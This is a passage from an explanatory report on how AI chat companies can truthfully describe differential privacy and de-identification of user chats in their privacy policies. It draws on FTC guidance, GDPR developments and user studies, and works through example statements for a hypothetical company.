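FTC staff warned in July 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous. A hash function converts an email address into a random-looking string, but the same address always produces the same string. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. In 2023, the FTC accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of sharing users' hashed email addresses with Facebook, which could match them to its own accounts. A chat company that replaces user IDs with hashes has the same problem.

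In February 2024, FTC staff also warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms. If a company collects chats under one privacy promise and then rewrites its policy to allow training on them, the change may be unfair or deceptive. Differential privacy would not fix this, because the company would still have broken its promise, however little the model revealed.

### Whether any law accepts a particular epsilon

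None of these laws or guidelines sets a value of ε that is sufficient for anonymity. The EU test depends on the likelihood of identification in a given context, and the California and FTC tests depend on what is reasonable. The US health privacy rule, which applies to hospitals and insurers but not to most consumer chatbots, lets an expert certify that the risk of identification is "very small", but does not define "very small" numerically. The US Census Bureau had to choose ε for the 2020 census because the law that makes census answers confidential does not specify a value.

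The EU could set a technical standard in future. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would write the relative view of personal data into the law's definition and let the Commission specify criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain recipients. The proposal does not set a value for ε. A fixed value would be easier for companies to apply than the present test, but easy to misuse unless the rules also fixed δ, the privacy unit and the set of releases covered.

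Until a legislator or regulator adopts such a rule, a company can use a small ε as evidence that its model is anonymous. It still has to show who could gain access to the model, what else those people know, and whether the guarantee covers everything the training data contain about each person.

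## How to word a policy statement that is true

No law gives a value of ε that a company could cite, so its policy has to describe the guarantee in enough detail for others to check it. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (*We Need a Standard*, 2025) interviewed 12 specialists in differential privacy about what a standard label should disclose. All 12 wanted it to include parameters such as ε and δ. Seven thought that people often overlook the privacy unit. One expected that having to state the unit would make some companies realise that their "user-level" privacy covers only a device.

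The specialists also wanted to know who holds the raw data and, less often, how anyone had vetted the software. A chat company has more to explain, because it stores the chats and continues to release models. Its statement should cover nine points.

| Point | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Which chats, files and ratings, and from which dates | Users assume that the promise includes uploaded files |
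| Privacy unit | Message, conversation, account or person | A small ε per message hides a large one per user |
| ε and δ | The total for all outputs together, and ρ if the noise is Gaussian | Each model looks safe on its own |
| Outputs | Every model, filter and report made from the chats | One unlisted model may have no limit at all |
| Period | Start and end dates, and whether the budget renews | A monthly ε grows without limit |
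| Access to raw chats | Staff, contractors, courts and buyers | Users think the noise hides their chats from these readers |
| Exclusions | Web text, safety uses, memory features, other people's chats | Users credit the guarantee with protection it does not give |
| Verification | Who checked which version, and how | Nobody can tell a proof from a working program |
| End of the budget | Whether the company stops or asks for consent to a higher total | The company quietly starts again from zero |

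### Four common sentences

"Your data are anonymous" is almost never true of stored chats, because a single recognisable user is enough to make it false, and differentially private training does not change that. The sentence could be true of a table of noisy counts with a small ε. For the chats themselves, a company could write:

> We store your chats with your account. Before training, we remove names and contact details from a copy, but someone could still recognise you from the rest of the text.

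This matters even more if the text leaves the company. OpenAI's June Europe policy uses the phrase "no longer identifies you" for data the company shares with third parties as well as data it analyses itself.

"No one can trace this to you" promises more than any ε above zero can deliver. With a total ε of 1 for everything in an account, and a tiny δ, a company could write:

> If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that we trained on your chats, studying our models can raise that to at most 73%, except in extremely rare cases. People who can open the stored chats may recognise you.

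"The model cannot remember your chats" is true if the company never trains on them and the chatbot cannot look them up. A model trained on chats may repeat passages it has memorised. A chatbot with a memory feature also remembers chats in the everyday sense, however the company trained the model. A company that trains on chats with differential privacy could write:

> Our models learn from your chats and could repeat something you wrote. Our training method limits how much your chats can increase the chance of that. If you switch on memory, the chatbot also uses facts from your earlier chats when it answers you.

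"We use differential privacy" can be true of a system that provides almost no privacy. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) describes a system that records which of 200 websites a person has visited and randomly changes 1% of the answers. About 198 of the 200 answers stay correct, but it still satisfies the definition of differential privacy, with ε = 920.

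The sentence can mislead specialists too. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), people who mention differential privacy without a unit normally mean user-level privacy, yet a dataset of web links that Facebook released protected only single actions. A better sentence gives the unit, the total and the period:

> We use differential privacy to train every model that learns from your chats. The total privacy budget for everything you write from one account, across all models released in 2027 and 2028, is ε = 2, with δ = one in a billion.

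### What readers understand

Most people would not know what to make of ε = 2. Researchers have tested several ways of explaining the guarantee to them.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 published descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic works, and condensed them into six. They then surveyed 1,208 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each respondent imagined being asked to share either their salary or their medical records. Six groups each read one of the descriptions, and a seventh read none. Like the originals, the six descriptions did not specify whether the organisation would hold the raw data.

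One description included the claim that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". People who read it had 2.6 times the odds of believing that a hacker could not learn their information, and 1.9 times the odds of believing that a court order could not expose it, compared with people who read no description. Both beliefs are wrong in the central model. None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share.

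In a separate survey of 1,216 people, Cummings and colleagues asked which leaks respondents would want to understand before sharing their information. About 60% chose sharing with other organisations, 52% chose hackers, and 41% chose published charts. Central differential privacy covers only the last of these. A chat company should begin its statement by saying who can read the chats, because the guarantee does not cover the two leaks that more respondents chose.

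*Models Matter* began with interviews of 24 US residents about metaphors, diagrams and labels modelled on food labels. The diagrams worked worst. Five of the eight people who saw them called them confusing, and two of the four who saw the diagram of the central model thought its "privacy barrier" kept hackers out, although it showed hackers on the unprotected side. Several interviewees thought differential privacy meant removing names.

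The researchers then tested eight kinds of explanation for each of the two models in a survey of 698 people. Labels that list who can see the data were a promising way to set accurate expectations. Explaining how the noise works was not enough by itself, but adding a short explanation of it to the label increased trust. The researchers assumed a small ε and wrote on the labels, without qualification, that certain people "will not be able to see your information". A company with a large ε cannot truthfully copy that wording.

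Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested ways to explain ε itself, with 963 people in the US. In their scenario, an employee wants to report in a staff survey that her manager does not support her. The manager knows that everyone else will give a favourable answer, and the company will send him a noisy count of the complaints. One explanation expressed ε as a number of possible reports out of 100:

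| ε | Reports that would make the manager think she complained, if she stays out | The same, if she complains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

A second explanation added a grid of icons to these numbers. A third showed five examples of noisy reports for each choice but gave no odds. One control group read about a survey without any privacy protection, and the other read a description of differential privacy that left out ε.

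Participants then answered two true-or-false questions about the manager's likely beliefs. The odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as high for people who saw the odds in words as for people who saw the sample reports, and 7.6 times as high for those who also saw the icons. People given the odds were also more likely than those whose description omitted ε to feel they had enough information. Fewer people were willing to share as ε rose and the protection weakened.

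These results are encouraging, but the questions mainly tested whether people could compare two numbers they were shown. People with better numeracy scored higher. Participants also did not feel that they understood the protection better from the explanations than from the description without ε. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on a policy covering several AI models over several years.

### A statement for a company with eight models

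Suppose a company called Lanternchat has ten million accounts and plans to train two models a year on its users' chats from 2027 to 2030. It uses the settings from the earlier eight-run example, which give a total ε of about 7.45.

To explain this as odds, Lanternchat has to redo Nanayakkara and colleagues' calculation for Gaussian noise. The eight models have a total μ of 1.265. An observer who chooses the more likely explanation is right with probability Φ(μ/2), or 74%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the observer instead knows that Lanternchat used someone's chats and is choosing between two versions of what they contain, μ can be twice as large, which raises that probability to 90%.

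The short version for users could read:

> We keep your chats for one year, linked to your account. Our staff and contractors can read some of them. A hacker who broke in, a court that ordered us to hand them over, or a company that bought us could read them too. The protection described below does not apply to any of these readers. From 2027 to 2030, we will train up to eight models on users' chats. We add random noise during training to limit what people can learn about you from the models. An expert who studied all eight models to find out whether we trained on your chats would be right at most 74 times out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. About once in 700 times, the expert could become more than 99% sure. An expert who already knew that we had used your chats, and had narrowed down what you wrote to two possibilities, could pick the right one up to 90 times out of 100. These limits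 do not cover what other people write about you. If our safety team flags one of your chats, we may use it to train safety filters without these limits. If you opt out, we will leave all your chats, old and new, out of future models, but models we have already trained will not change. After the eighth model, we will not train on your chats again unless you agree to a higher limit.

A technical annex would give specialists the details.

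| Point | Lanternchat's annex |
|---|---|
| Data covered | Text, uploaded files and ratings from consumer accounts whose holders have not opted out |
| Privacy unit | Everything in one account, added or removed. Someone with two accounts counts as two units |
| Total for all eight models | ρ = 0.8. This gives ε = 7.45 at δ = 10⁻⁶, or ε = 8.94 at δ = 10⁻⁹ |
| Total for replacing an account's contents | ρ = 3.2, or ε = 16.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
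| Each model | 2,000 steps on all the data, clipping per account, noise multiplier 100, ρ = 0.1, ε = 2.45 at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
| Outputs | Eight named models, every saved version of them, and their replies to prompts that contain no stored chats |
| Period | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2030. The budget does not renew |
| Access to raw chats | Named teams and contractors, with a log of each access. Courts and buyers as described above |
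| Exclusions | Web text used in pretraining, other accounts' chats, the memory feature, internal usage counts. Accounts with flagged chats have no finite total |
| Choice of settings | Tests on public text only |
| Verification | An outside auditor reads the code for each run and plants test accounts. The audit can refute these figures but not prove them |
| End of the budget | The training system blocks any run that would take an account above ρ = 0.8. With the holder's consent, a ninth run would raise the total to ε = 7.95 |

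The annex adds a smaller δ suited to a service with ten million accounts, and gives ρ so a specialist can calculate ε for any other δ.

A user who reads the short version may well opt out, which would be reasonable given a total ε of 7.45. If Lanternchat added enough noise to lower the total to 2.45, the expert would be right at most 59 times out of 100 about whether Lanternchat had used someone's chats, and at most 67 times out of 100 about which of two versions they contained.

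### A statement for a company that only removes identifiers

A company that does not use differential privacy can still be honest about what it does. In this draft, the error rate is invented but similar to the benchmark result for OpenAI's masking model:

> We train our models on your chats unless you opt out. We first make a copy without your user ID. A program masks the names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers it finds in the copy. In our tests, it missed about 2 in every 100. The copy keeps everything else you wrote, including anything about your work, health or family. Our staff and contractors can read it, and someone could recognise you from it. Our models may learn details from your chats and repeat them to other people. We train and test the models to make this less likely, but we have not calculated a limit on what they can reveal about you. If you delete a chat, we delete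 the original within 30 days, but we can no longer tell which copy is yours, so we may keep the copy and train on it for up to five years.

The draft avoids the words "anonymous" and "de-identified", which the EDPB advises against using if people can still be identified. The first paragraph is close to what Anthropic already publishes about de-linking and filtering. The remaining paragraphs explain what stays in the text, who reads it and what deletion cannot undo, which users need to know to judge that processing.

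This company makes a weaker promise than Lanternchat, but people can still check it. An auditor could measure how many names the program misses, and a regulator could ask to see who has access to the copies.

### Would the numbers mislead people?

Some specialists whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed feared that people would compare values of ε and draw the wrong conclusions. Smart and colleagues' website example shows how easily this could happen. Their most private version changes 49% of the 200 answers, so each answer in the table has only a 51% chance of being true, and the table reveals almost nothing about whether someone visited a particular site. The total ε is still about 8 (which they round up to 9) because it covers all 200 answers, so a reader who has heard that ε should be below 1 would reject this version.

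Risk estimates in percentages can also confuse people. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) collected reactions to a tool that uses AI to estimate privacy risks. One participant described a character who could not tell whether the assessment meant she was "more or less likely to be identified".

*Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) notes that differential privacy treats risk as relative, individual and worst-case, and that people may not think of risk that way. Even if the vet understands the numbers, she may want to know how likely her clients are to find out about her illness. She can't work that out from ε alone, because it also depends on what her clients already know and what other people have written.

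These are good reasons to leave a bare ε out of the short version, but weaker reasons for a company to keep it secret, because descriptions without numbers also misled people in Cummings and colleagues' survey. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) points out that different readers need different explanations, because a member of the public may be deciding whether to take part, while a regulator wants to verify that an organisation has dealt with the risk. Journalists and researchers can also use an annex to challenge the company on behalf of users who never open it.

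Most users probably won't read even a clear statement closely. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), 293 parents considered a learning app for children, saw one of six versions of its privacy policy, and took a quiz on it. In three of the versions, parents who scored below 80% had to review the policy and retake the quiz. In the other three, they didn't have to, and 97.3% of those who scored below 80% consented anyway. So a company cannot treat a click on "I agree" as proof that a user understood the limits of the guarantee.

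### Would the label excuse more collection?

Privacy theatre means measures that make people feel protected while doing little to protect them. For example, a company might advertise differential privacy but choose a huge ε, then collect more data from reassured users.

Smart and colleagues tested this with 308 US adults. They asked participants to share a year of browsing history, then told them at the end that none had been collected. The system would change 1%, 25% or 49% of the answers. Some participants read a description from Uber that omitted ε, some read one adapted from Apple that gave ε without explaining it, and the rest read how many of their answers would change.

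The researchers found no significant effect of either the wording or ε on whether people shared, and neither did a larger follow-up. This gives no evidence that vague wording, such as Uber's description, tricked people into sharing when the protection was useless. About 76% of participants gave the same answer before and after reading about the protection. Many of those who shared wanted to help the researchers or felt they had nothing to hide.

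The result does not settle the question. Only 36% of participants were unwilling to share at the start, so the experiment included few people whom a misleading label could have persuaded. People may also trust university researchers more than they trust a company. Participants overestimated how well they understood the explanations. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' study, the odds of sharing were almost four times as high for people who saw sample reports as for people whose description omitted ε, although the sample reports were the explanation people understood least. The survey in that study was imaginary, but the finding suggests that an explanation can encourage people to share without informing them.

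A company that trains on chats by default doesn't need to persuade users to share them. It is more likely to misuse its differential privacy guarantee by citing it to justify keeping chats longer or making the opt-out harder to find. The guarantee doesn't show that the company needs five years of chats, so the policy should justify the retention period separately.

Masking names can give a false impression of protection just as differential privacy can, but a published ε makes the false impression easier to expose. Anyone with the formula can show that ε = 920 is worthless, whereas critics can't calculate anything from the term "de-identified". Publishing ε helps only if someone checks it. Smart and colleagues argue that individuals should not have to judge whether a company's protection is adequate, and suggest expert audits and action by policymakers.

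### Would a fixed promise tie the company's hands?

In 2027, Lanternchat cannot know which models it will need in 2030. If it has used up the budget by then and finds a serious fault that only real conversations could help fix, the promise would stop it from training on the chats of anyone who had been in all eight runs.

The restriction limits the company less than it seems to. The company could still train on public text, on chats from newer users with privacy budget left, or on conversations generated by models it has already trained with differential privacy. It could also keep one of the eight runs in reserve for unexpected needs. If it expects to need more models, it could train 16 within the same total privacy budget by using about 41% more noise in each.

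The company cannot raise the limit later without telling anyone. The new total would have to include the earlier models, so a user who agreed to a ninth run should see ε = 7.95, not the 2.45 for the new model alone.

A company that is unwilling to commit for four years can make a weaker promise that is still true. It could publish a running total after each model, such as "ε = 5.10 after four models", and state that the total will rise with every new model and has no upper limit. Users would then know the total so far and could leave before the company trains the next model.
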